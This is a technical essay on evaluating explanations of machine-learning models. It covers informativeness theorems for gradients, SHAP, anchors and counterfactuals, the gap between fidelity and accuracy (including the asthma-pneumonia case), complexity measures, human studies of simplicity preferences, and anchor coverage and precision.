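An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a single function is enough. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x0 is a non-trivial explanation because it rules out trees that jump exactly at x0, but it is worthless because the reader learns nothing else about where the jumps are.

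Günther and colleagues therefore add a stronger requirement. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and consider every combination of outputs that the functions in each set could produce on S. The explanation is informative if

Pr(F_explain on S allows fewer combinations than F_predict on S) > 0

If the probability is zero for every sample size, the explanation is uninformative. It does not let the reader rule out any model behavior on a finite set of other inputs that they could not already rule out.

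The tautology leaves F_explain equal to F_predict. The complete parameter list shrinks F_explain to the single function f, so by this standard no explanation could be more informative. Günther and colleagues accept such results because they consider informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a good explanation. Whether people can use the information is a separate question. Colin and colleagues, for example, studied it by having people predict an image classifier's outputs.

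### A slope that holds for a thousandth of a unit

The function

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.01. On a graph of ordinary size, nobody could tell them apart. Its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, going through a full cycle every 0.0063 units.

At x = 0 the slope is 11. A reader who took this as a guide would expect the output to rise by 1.1 if x increased by 0.1, but it rises by only 0.095. At x = 0.00314 the slope is −9, so the same reader would expect a fall of 0.9, but the output rises by 0.105. The slope is negative at about 47% of inputs, even though the function climbs steadily on any larger scale. Each of these gradients is exactly right about the model and would score perfectly on Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure for sufficiently tiny changes to the input.

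This function belongs to a class that Günther and colleagues call noisy linear functions, which are differentiable and stay within a small distance of some straight line. Gradients are informative if the reader knows that the model is exactly linear, because one slope and one prediction fix the whole line. They proved that gradients are uninformative for noisy linear functions, however small the noise. The same is true if the model could be any differentiable function, and the proof for that case is short:

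1. Take any function g in F_predict, meaning any differentiable function that agrees with the model f at x0. Draw a random sample of other inputs.
2. With probability 1, none of the sampled inputs is exactly x0. Some small ball around x0 therefore contains none of them.
3. Build a new function that equals f in the inner half of the ball and g everywhere outside the ball, with a smooth join between the two.
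4. At x0 the new function has the same output and the same gradient as f, so it belongs to F_explain. On the whole sample it has the same outputs as g.

Since g could be any function in F_predict, learning the gradient doesn't rule out any behaviour on the sample. For noisy linear functions, the new function must also stay close to a line, so the proof uses a small enough ball.

A limit on the size of the slope doesn't rescue the reader. The slope of the example is never steeper than 11, but it changes very fast. Gradients become informative if the reader also knows a limit β on how fast the slope can change, since the proof's sudden switch from f to g then becomes impossible. In one dimension, for y greater than x0, such a limit guarantees that

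f(y) ≥ f(x0) + slope·(y − x0) − (β/2)·(y − x0)²

If the slope is 11 and β is 1, the output is guaranteed to stay above its starting value for the next 22 units. In the example, the slope is still 11 but β is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only 0.0022 units. Both cases count as informative, because a random sample has some chance of landing in even a tiny interval. The definition is therefore easy to satisfy, which makes it more striking when an explanation does not satisfy it.

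### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for other popular methods. A "strong" counterfactual is the closest input with a different prediction, and a "weak" one is any input with a different prediction.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on the slope; any polynomial | The reader knows limits on the slope and on how fast it changes, or on a polynomial's degree and coefficients |
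| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one per feature | The reader knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The reader knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | No such result | The model is a decision tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | The reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on how fast the score changes plus the counterfactual's score |
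| Strong counterfactual | No such result | The model is a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP averages the model's outputs over a large range of inputs. But SHAP values at x0 depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x0. If the features are continuous, like body temperature measured with unlimited precision, a random sample contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each sampled input, give that box any output, and adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average the same. A tree with at most K levels can't do this, because it has at most 2^K different outputs and the sample may require all of them.

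The negative result applies even to models that add up a separate function of each feature. SHAP should work best on these models, because it recovers each feature's contribution exactly, measured against that feature's average contribution. But a reader who knows the contribution of an income of 30,000 can't infer anything about the contribution of 30,100 without also knowing that the income function doesn't change sharply between nearby incomes.

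An anchor describes what the model usually does across a whole region of inputs. If its precision is below 100%, say 95%, the exceptions could be anywhere in that region, including at the inputs the reader cares about.

Suppose a lender refuses someone with an income of 30,000 and tells them that it would have approved them at 32,000. If this counterfactual is weak, the model might still refuse them at 33,000. With a strong counterfactual, they would at least know that no smaller change would have been enough. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so the counterfactuals people receive are weak. The lender could help by also giving the model's score at 32,000 and a limit on how fast the score changes with income. If positive scores lead to approval, the score at 32,000 is 0.1, and the score changes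 by at most 0.1 for every 1,000 of income, then the model approves every income between 31,000 and 33,000, other things being equal.

More explanations of the same kind don't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided the anchors don't overlap. This matters because analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get a picture of the whole model.

### How far the negative results reach

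In these theorems, whether an explanation is informative depends as much on what the reader already knows as on the model. A tree with three levels is simple, but its SHAP values are uninformative to someone who thinks it could have any number of levels. A gradient is also uninformative to a reader who already knows that every candidate model has the same one. The same explanation can therefore inform an engineer who chose the tree's depth limit but not the applicant who receives it.

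Supplying the missing knowledge is sometimes easy. For example, a lender that uses shallow trees can publish their maximum depth. An explanation can also include a warning about its limits. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable gradient explanation, which gives the gradient at x0, a radius r and a number δ. Within distance r of x0, the gradients at any two points differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. Together, these are informative even if nothing else limits how fast the function's gradient can change. For the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x), δ would be about 10,000 over any radius that covers a full cycle, and a reader who understood that number would know not to extrapolate from the gradient. Another useful explanation of this function would be "the output is x, to within 0.01", which omits the slope at x0 but constrains the model's output everywhere.

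The word "uninformative" also has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the proofs, the sample comes first and the model is then constructed to fit it. Take an anchor with 95% precision and ten random applicants who satisfy its condition. Some deep tree with that anchor gives all ten the opposite prediction, so this outcome is still possible under the definition. But for any particular tree chosen in advance, the chance of this is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about one in ten trillion. A lender's model exists before the next applicants arrive, so a reader has good reason to expect that most of them will get the usual prediction. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of high-probability argument to future research.

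The objection is a better defense of anchors than of gradients. An anchor's precision is a share of a population, so a reader can use it to estimate the odds for a random member of that population. A slope at one point can't be used to estimate any odds unless the reader assumes that the function is fairly smooth. Even an anchor guarantees nothing about a specific applicant, who may be among the exceptions.

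The definition also depends on which inputs turn up in practice. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree, and each is "yes" half the time. Model A outputs 1 or −1 according to the first feature, and model B according to the second. When both features are "yes", SHAP attributes the whole output to the first feature for model A and to the second for model B. Both explanations are correct, but the models behave identically on every case that occurs, so neither explanation narrows down what will happen on such cases. Günther and colleagues proved a general version of this for functions with an average output of zero. The explanations would still be useful if the features later started to disagree, because the models would then make different predictions and a reader who had seen the SHAP values would know which to expect.

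Günther and colleagues conjecture informally that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. They proved a version for tabular data and left text and language models for later work. If the conjecture holds in general, it is a problem for developers, who turn to post-hoc explanations when a model is too complicated to read. Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for people to stop using post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues still see a role for uninformative explanations in exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong hunch does less harm than it would to an applicant challenging a refusal.

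### Faithful to a model, but not to the data

An explanation can be readable and informative and still mislead people because the model is wrong, which fidelity can't detect. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested natural-language explanations of formulas produced by symbolic regression, a method that searches for an equation to fit a dataset. On one artificial dataset, some of the formulas fitted very badly, with an R² as low as 0.12, but 90% of the attempts to explain them faithfully succeeded. The paper calls this separation between fidelity and fit desirable, since users get an accurate description of what the model computes whether or not the model is good. That is right for a user who wants to know about the model, but an accurate description of a badly fitting equation can mislead a user who wants to know about the data.

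*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured the gap for linear surrogates. A network's linearity score, λ, is the R² of its best linear surrogate, measured against the network's outputs rather than the real outcomes. A score of 1 means the network behaves like a linear function.

Eshbaugh first checked the score on noisy artificial data following the curve x·sin(x). A network fitted the data well (R² of 0.98), but the linear surrogate explained almost none of the network's behaviour (λ of −0.01). Eshbaugh then trained three models on a dataset of medical insurance costs: a network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear regression fitted directly to the costs.

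| Model | R² against the network | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear regression on the data | Not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate captures 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but it predicts costs worse than a linear regression that never used the network. The network's advantage over the linear regression is only 9 percentage points of variance, so a surrogate can miss most of what makes the network better and still have a fidelity of 0.92.

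This doesn't fully explain why the surrogate did worse than the ordinary regression. If a network predicted the average cost for every kind of patient exactly, the best straight line through its outputs would be the same as the one through the data. The gap between 0.67 and 0.78 must therefore come from systematic errors in the network or from fitting the lines to limited data. The example shows that fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a different network might produce a much smaller gap.

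In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the extremes. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Test data | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

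The surrogate is equally faithful in the middle and at the top. But it predicts much worse than the network in the middle and better at the top, where the network does badly because the homes are unlike those it was trained on. A fidelity score of 0.65 isn't high, so this doesn't test near-perfect fidelity, but it shows that someone who knew only the score couldn't have told which model to trust.

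Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already separated fidelity from what they call generalizability, which they assess for a surrogate by testing its predictions on new data. In these terms, the insurance surrogate has a fidelity of 0.92 and a generalizability of 0.67, and a developer should report both.

### From the model to a scientific claim

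Scientists who use machine learning often want to learn about the world rather than the model. They might train a network to predict a disease, then treat the features the network relies on as clues to the cause. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite similar work in fields from neuroscience to economics. They argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation can't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Assessing them doesn't involve examining the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

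In a simple example from 2021, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, and maps of important pixels showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. They differed between positive and negative images because the images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half. The maps highlighted markers and cloudy areas of lung in the same way, so only a reader who knew about X-rays could tell which was a sign of illness.

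Data from new hospitals exposed that mistake, but they can't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that patient positioning might be such a feature. If so, a model that uses position and a model that uses signs of illness would make the same predictions for every available patient, however many hospitals took part. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but to find or create that case, a researcher must already suspect that position matters. Neither the model's accuracy nor the explanation's fidelity can provide grounds for that suspicion.

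Oh and Jin go further by imagining a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. They argue that its explanation would still not justify a claim about structure, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. If a scientist happened to have a model with the right mechanism, her belief would be true by luck. This argument is convincing for claims about the internal steps of a process, but less so for claims about how outcomes vary with inputs, which Oh and Jin also seem to include when they define structure as "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation". If the model and the phenomenon agree on every input, a faithful statement about which input changes would alter the model's output is also true of the phenomenon. No real model has been shown to meet that condition, so this objection to their argument makes little practical difference.

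Researchers could respond by building known causes into the model, so that it can work only in the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the world, but the scientist would already have put that knowledge into the model. They also accept that a faithful explanation of an ordinary model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that researchers then check the suggestion against theory, comparable systems or new experiments.

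### Why asthma seemed to protect patients from pneumonia

The best-known example of a model that was faithful to its data but dangerous to use comes from a mid-1990s project. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

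The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the researchers had no doubt that these had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, for instance, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, because they could fix the asthma problem there by changing one number.

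Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and found the pattern again. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than the other models they tried, including logistic regression and random forests, and doctors could inspect all 56 of its terms as graphs. The graph for asthma showed a lower predicted risk. The graphs were the model itself, so they explained it with complete fidelity without any post-hoc method, and improving the explanation couldn't have removed the error.

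The explanation "a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk" is useful to an auditor deciding whether a hospital can use the model. It reveals a dangerous feature of the model, and the hospital can delete the term or redraw the graph before anyone gets hurt. But the same explanation is badly misleading for a patient or medical researcher who wants to know whether asthma protects people from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". Following the model's predictions would mean withholding the care that lowers their risk.

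Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired version is a good model for health insurers, who want to forecast what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose that care. A test set drawn from the same hospitals can't reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in it also received intensive care, so a model that learns the pattern scores higher.

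Because the explanation was faithful, the researchers had an accurate statement to check, but they needed medical knowledge to recognise that it was dangerous. Other terms were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had been treated earlier or more aggressively. They proposed to investigate before deciding whether to remove the terms.

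## Measuring how simple an explanation is

Doctors could check the pneumonia model because it had only 56 terms. A large network has too many parameters for anyone to check by reading a list of them. Developers who want people to check their explanations need to measure how much a reader has to take in, and the obvious way is to count the parts of the explanation, such as its terms.

### What to count

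Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure the complexity of a feature attribution by counting the features with non-zero values. For an explanation by examples, they count the examples. For a rule-based explanation, one can count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or the features that the conditions use. Researchers who study a network's internal parts similarly count how many internal features are active at once.

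Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A lower value means a simpler explanation on all three, but they warn that the measures may rank explanations differently.

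Suppose a lender has 256 branches and its model uses 256 features, so identifying one feature takes 8 bits. Explanation A is that the model approves applicants from certain branches, with a list marking each branch "yes" or "no". The branches marked "yes" happen to be the even-numbered ones. Explanation B is that the model approves anyone who meets 20 yes-or-no conditions, with no pattern to which 20 features they involve.

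| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features mentioned | 1 | 20 | A |
| Description length, written out in full | 8 + 256 = 264 bits | 20 × 8 = 160 bits | B |
| Shortest program | Short, because "even numbers" replaces the list | Nearly 100 bits for most sets of 20, even if their order doesn't matter | A |

A reader of the full list of branches would probably find B simpler until someone pointed out the pattern. Each measure also has a weakness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that parsimony counts a very complicated entity the same as a trivial one. Description length depends on what the reader already knows, so they define it relative to a background theory. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and no procedure can compute it for every explanation. For a heat map, the size of the compressed image file is a convenient substitute, and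 researchers have compared it with how much the map helps people.

### Effective complexity

An attribution may give every feature a non-zero number even though only a few matter much. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore propose effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that, when held fixed, keep the expected prediction error below a chosen tolerance ε. For an input x* with prediction f(x*), the calculation is:

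1. Rank the features by the absolute size of their attributions.
2. Hold the top k features at their values in x*.
3. Draw the other features at random, run the model, and record the error ℓ(f(x*), f(x)), where x is the altered input.
4. Repeat step 3 and average the errors.
5. Report the smallest k for which the average is less than ε.

For the small model from the discussion of fidelity measures, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3, the score at the input (1, 1, 1) is 1 and the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the complexity is 3. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the error is the squared difference in scores. With only x3 fixed, x1 and x2 are both 0 a quarter of the time, which lowers the score by 0.6, so the average error is 0.36/4 = 0.09. With x3 and x1 fixed, x2 makes no difference and the error is 0. The effective complexity is therefore 2 if the tolerance is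 0.01, but 1 if it is 0.1.

Setting the tolerance ε means deciding how much error the reader can accept. A lender might base it on how far a score can move without changing the loan decision. If the tolerance has no such basis, a developer can make an explanation look simpler just by raising ε.

### The test on Park's function

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested their measures on a function from Jeong Soo Park's 1992 thesis. It has six inputs between 0 and 1:

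f(x) = (2/3)·e^(x0 + x1) − x3·sin(x2) + x2

The last two inputs, x4 and x5, have no effect. Three gradient methods were compared with random attributions at the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86). Saliency here means the plain gradient.

| Method | Complexity | Monotonicity | Effective complexity | Non-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 0.99 | 3 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 4 | 0.82 | 3 | 0 |
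| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0.59 | 4 | 0 |
| Random | 6 | 0.12 | 6 | 2 |

Monotonicity and non-sensitivity measure the fidelity of attributions. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the errors that result when each feature alone is unknown, so 1 is best. Non-sensitivity counts the features that have a nonzero attribution but don't affect the model, plus those that affect the model but have an attribution of zero, so 0 is best. The random attributions score 2 on non-sensitivity because they gave weight to both irrelevant inputs.

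Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez don't state the tolerance they used, but the function is simple enough that we can work out which tolerances would give their results. The errors below assume squared error and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same assumptions reproduce the monotonicity scores of all three gradient methods.

| Method | Order of features | Error with top two fixed | Top three fixed | All four fixed |
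|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | x0 and x1 (tied), x3, x2 | 0.106 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | x1, x3, x0, x2 | 0.53 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | x1, x2, x3, x0 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0 |

Any tolerance between 0.0024 and 0.106 gives the published scores of 3, 3 and 4. At 0.001, all three methods would score 4. At 0.2, saliency would score 2, input times gradient 3 and integrated gradients 4.

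The table also shows that effective complexity depends on more than simplicity. Integrated gradients scores worse because it ranks x0 last, although leaving out x0 causes the largest error. At a tolerance of 0.05, any explanation of this function needs at least three features, so the poor ranking adds one feature to bring the score to 4. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the model was complicated or the explanation ranked its features badly.

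Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that three features are enough because x2 hardly matters when x3 is 0.99. They approximate sin(x2) as x2, which reduces x2 − 0.99·sin(x2) to 0.01·x2, and this is never more than 0.01. But sin(1) is about 0.84, so the exact term reaches 0.17 at x2 = 1. That is about 12% of the exponential term, which is 1.37 at the chosen point, while the approximation gives less than 1%.

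Their conclusion holds if the tolerance is loose enough. Of the four active features, x2 is still the least important here, and leaving it free causes an average squared error of only 0.0024. But under the approximation that error would be below 0.00001, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect x2 to be negligible at a tolerance of 0.001. The claim also depends on x3 being close to 1, because if x3 were 0, the term would be x2 itself.

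In a second test, they explained how a network that sorts news excerpts by topic had classified one excerpt. All three gradient methods gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, but effective complexity was 17 for saliency, 13 for input times gradient and 6 for integrated gradients. They then kept each method's important words and replaced the rest with random ones. The network's prediction stayed the same for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, so six words from integrated gradients preserved the prediction about as often as 17 from saliency. Integrated gradients had come last of the three on Park's function, and one function and one news excerpt are too little evidence to choose between the methods in general.

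### Whether people prefer fewer causes

These measures are based on the assumption that simpler explanations are better for the reader. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption, but with explanations of events rather than models.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. But they may just have been reasoning about probability, because one disease is usually more likely than two.

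To separate the two motives, Lombrozo told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease, varying the numbers so that the two-disease explanation was sometimes more likely. Another 48 students got either an extra piece of information or a different question.

| What the students were told or asked | How likely two diseases were, compared with one | Chose one disease |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each disease | 2 times as likely | 67% |
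| Frequency of each disease | 10 times as likely | 39% |
| Frequency of each disease | 1.5 times as likely | 61% |
| The same, but asked for the "most likely" explanation | 1.5 times as likely | 46% |
| The same, plus how many aliens had both diseases | 1.5 times as likely | 17% |

As a group, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about four times as likely as the other, and then used the frequencies properly. The preference mostly disappeared when they no longer had to work out the probability of having both diseases. Changing the question to ask what was "most likely" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People therefore seem to use simplicity in place of a probability they don't know or can't easily calculate.

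Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam's Rattle*, found something similar with a toy that had a light and a fan. A blue chip turned on both, a red chip turned on only the light, and a green chip turned on only the fan. The experimenter knocked over a bag of chips, the light and fan came on, and participants said which chips had fallen into the toy. When the two explanations were equally likely, eight of 16 children, aged about four to six, said a blue chip and only one said a red and a green. When the two-chip explanation was six times as likely, five said blue and ten said red and green. Adults, who could see the numbers of chips, mostly gave the two-chip answer throughout.

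Probability only partly explains the preference for simple explanations, however. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) had 233 adults rate explanations of the alien's symptoms on 100-point scales. The simple explanation scored 36 points higher. The gap was still 27 points after allowing for each person's own estimates of how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. A second study gave those figures to another 233 adults, and the preference became weaker in ratings of probability but hardly changed in ratings of satisfaction.

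The kind of simplicity matters too. In a study that Lombrozo reviewed in 2016, people compared explanations for, for example, a patient's weight loss and fatigue. One explanation was that the patient had two unexplained conditions, reduced appetite and insomnia. The other was that depression had caused both conditions, which makes three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. People preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes and showed no sign of caring about the total number. Simplicity measured by counting every cause would favour the first explanation, contrary to people's preference.

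### Matching the explanation to the event

The preference for simplicity can also reverse. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, reports that the preference was strong when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and reversed in a third arrangement. Other researchers found that people preferred explanations with more causes for real questions, such as why China's population kept growing under its one-child policy.

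Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, suggest that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. They tested this in four studies, using stories such as a university having a great year:

- In the first, 286 people read either one detail about each event or three. On a nine-point scale, they expected a satisfying explanation to need a complexity of 4.95 for one detail and 5.59 for three.
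- In the second, 201 people wrote their own explanations. They wrote about 31 words for the events with three details and 26 for the others, but gave almost the same number of causes.
- In the third, 523 people rated explanations from the second study. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones.
- In the fourth, 253 people read two details that were either both good or both bad, or one of each. They expected the mixed stories to need explanations about half a point more complex.

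The effects are consistent but small, and the third study supports only part of the idea. People were more satisfied with complex explanations even when the event was simple, so matching only changed the strength of that preference. The written explanations differed mainly in detail, not in the number of causes, so counting causes would have missed most of what the raters meant by complexity.

If the same holds for explanations of models, people may distrust a two-feature explanation of a decision they consider complicated. None of these studies tested that, and they measured satisfaction, which can differ from how easily people use an explanation.

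### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, directly measured how well people could use explanations. They wrote sets of if-then rules like those a machine-learning system might produce. They told participants that the system used these rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The three tasks were to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and say whether changing one fact would make a difference.

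Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They kept only those who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria, which left 52 to 70 people per experiment. The figures below are the estimated changes in response time for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
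| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 seconds (not significant) | +0.9 seconds (not significant) |
| Concepts written into the rules instead of named separately | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one setting after correction for the number of tests. According to the paper's text, that setting was meals, but its table shows much stronger evidence for medicines. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making mistakes.

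The last row of the table shows a problem with using description length to measure simplicity. Defining a recurring concept once and then using its name can shorten an explanation, but readers were slower with named concepts than with longer rules that spelled the concepts out. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

The comparison between concepts and lines is less clear because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply. Some of the extra time per concept may come from the additional reasoning steps, and a concept that readers could skip might take much less time.

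The published version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, proposes using such results to choose complexity penalties when training models. A penalty based on these figures would be larger for a new concept than for an extra line. Its size would depend on the task, since in the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to predict a recommendation.

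### Short explanations that are false

An attribution for Park's function that gives a nonzero value only to x2 has a complexity of 1, a better score than that of any method in the test, although x2 is the least important of the four active features. An attribution that gives every feature a value of zero has a complexity of 0.

Effective complexity catches both of these because computing it involves running the model. But it uses the attributions only to rank features by absolute size, so it can't detect a wrong sign. If every sign in the saliency explanation were reversed, the explanation would imply that raising x0 lowers the output, when it actually raises the output. Its effective complexity would still be 3, and its other three scores in the test wouldn't change either, because none of them depends on signs.

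Simplicity also can't show which of two explanations is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, each of which looked valid. Counting entities or bits would rank one mechanism above the other even if both were wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat simplicity as one virtue among several, alongside accuracy on the data used to build the explanation and success on new data.

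Readers who like a simple explanation may not notice that the evidence is against it. In another of Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, 108 students viewed individual aliens' disease test results instead of reading the totals. They then chose an explanation and estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the one-disease explanation, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated it at 8%. The true figure was about 7%. The 2016 review reports that such overestimates were larger when people chose an explanation before recalling the frequencies, which suggests that choosing the simple explanation had distorted their memory of the evidence.

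## Measuring how broadly an explanation applies

A short explanation may still apply to only one case. A reader who wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere also needs a broad explanation, and "broad" has three different senses:

- Coverage is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies.
- Tolerance of change is how much of an input can vary without altering the prediction, provided that the parts named in the explanation stay fixed.
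- Unification is how far the explanation joins separate observations under one account.

An explanation can be broad in one sense and narrow in another, so a single score for broadness would hide a choice between them.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose a lender's model refuses 500 of 1,000 applicants. It refuses all 20 applicants who satisfy rule A and 380 of the 400 who satisfy rule B.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
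|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2% | 40% |
| Precision | 100% | 95% |
| Share of the 500 refusals that satisfy the rule | 4% | 76% |
| Refusal rate among everyone else | 49% | 20% |

A refused applicant who satisfies rule A learns that the model refused everyone who met the same conditions. An applicant who satisfies rule B learns that refusal was very likely, but also that the model approved 20 people who met the conditions, and may ask what was different about them. Rule B does not guarantee the outcome for any particular person, which is the limitation behind Günther and colleagues' theorem on anchors. Applicants cannot learn from either rule what would happen if they stopped satisfying it.

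An auditor who wants to understand the lender's policy learns much more from rule B. It accounts for most of the refusals, and its 20 exceptions are few enough to examine. Accounting for all 500 refusals would take at least 25 rules the size of rule A. But a rule with low coverage can still be important. If rule A were "born abroad and under 25", it could be evidence of unlawful discrimination, and an auditor who looked only at high-coverage rules would miss it.

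Precision has to be compared with a baseline. If the model refused 950 of the 1,000 applicants, rule B's precision of 95% would be no better than guessing "refused" for everyone.

Rule A's perfect record is also limited evidence, because it covers only 20 applicants. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample that wasn't used to find the rules, 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true precision as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives about 93% for rule B. The lender can reduce the uncertainty by running the model on more inputs that satisfy rule A.

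### How the anchors method chooses a rule

Lombrozo asks whether an explanation is broader than a rival if it predicts more observations but with lower probability, and notes that most research has avoided such cases. The anchors method can't avoid them. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision τ, which was 95% in their experiments, and search for a rule A that does the following:

maximise cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

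Here prec(A) is the rule's precision, cov(A) is the probability that an input drawn from a distribution D satisfies the rule, and δ is the accepted risk that the true precision falls short of τ. With τ at 95%, the method would choose rule B over rule A if it could confirm that B's precision was high enough. With τ at 99%, it would reject rule B.

The method requires a minimum precision because the best choice would otherwise always be the empty rule, which applies to every input. It also prefers rules with higher coverage, since it could otherwise return a rule that lists every feature of the input, which is always a valid anchor but "of little use".

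Coverage varies a lot. For three models that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, anchors covered 17% to 29% of cases on average. One of these anchors had a single condition, a credit score of at most 649. For three models that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested, the averages were 1% to 7%. Predictions near a model's decision boundary tend to have the narrowest anchors. For example, one model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions.

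The meaning of coverage also depends on D. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw D from real records, so coverage estimates a share of real cases. For text, they make D from variants of the sentence they want to explain, replacing some words with similar ones. The coverage of a text anchor is therefore a share of those variants, and it doesn't measure how many real reviews contain the anchor's words.

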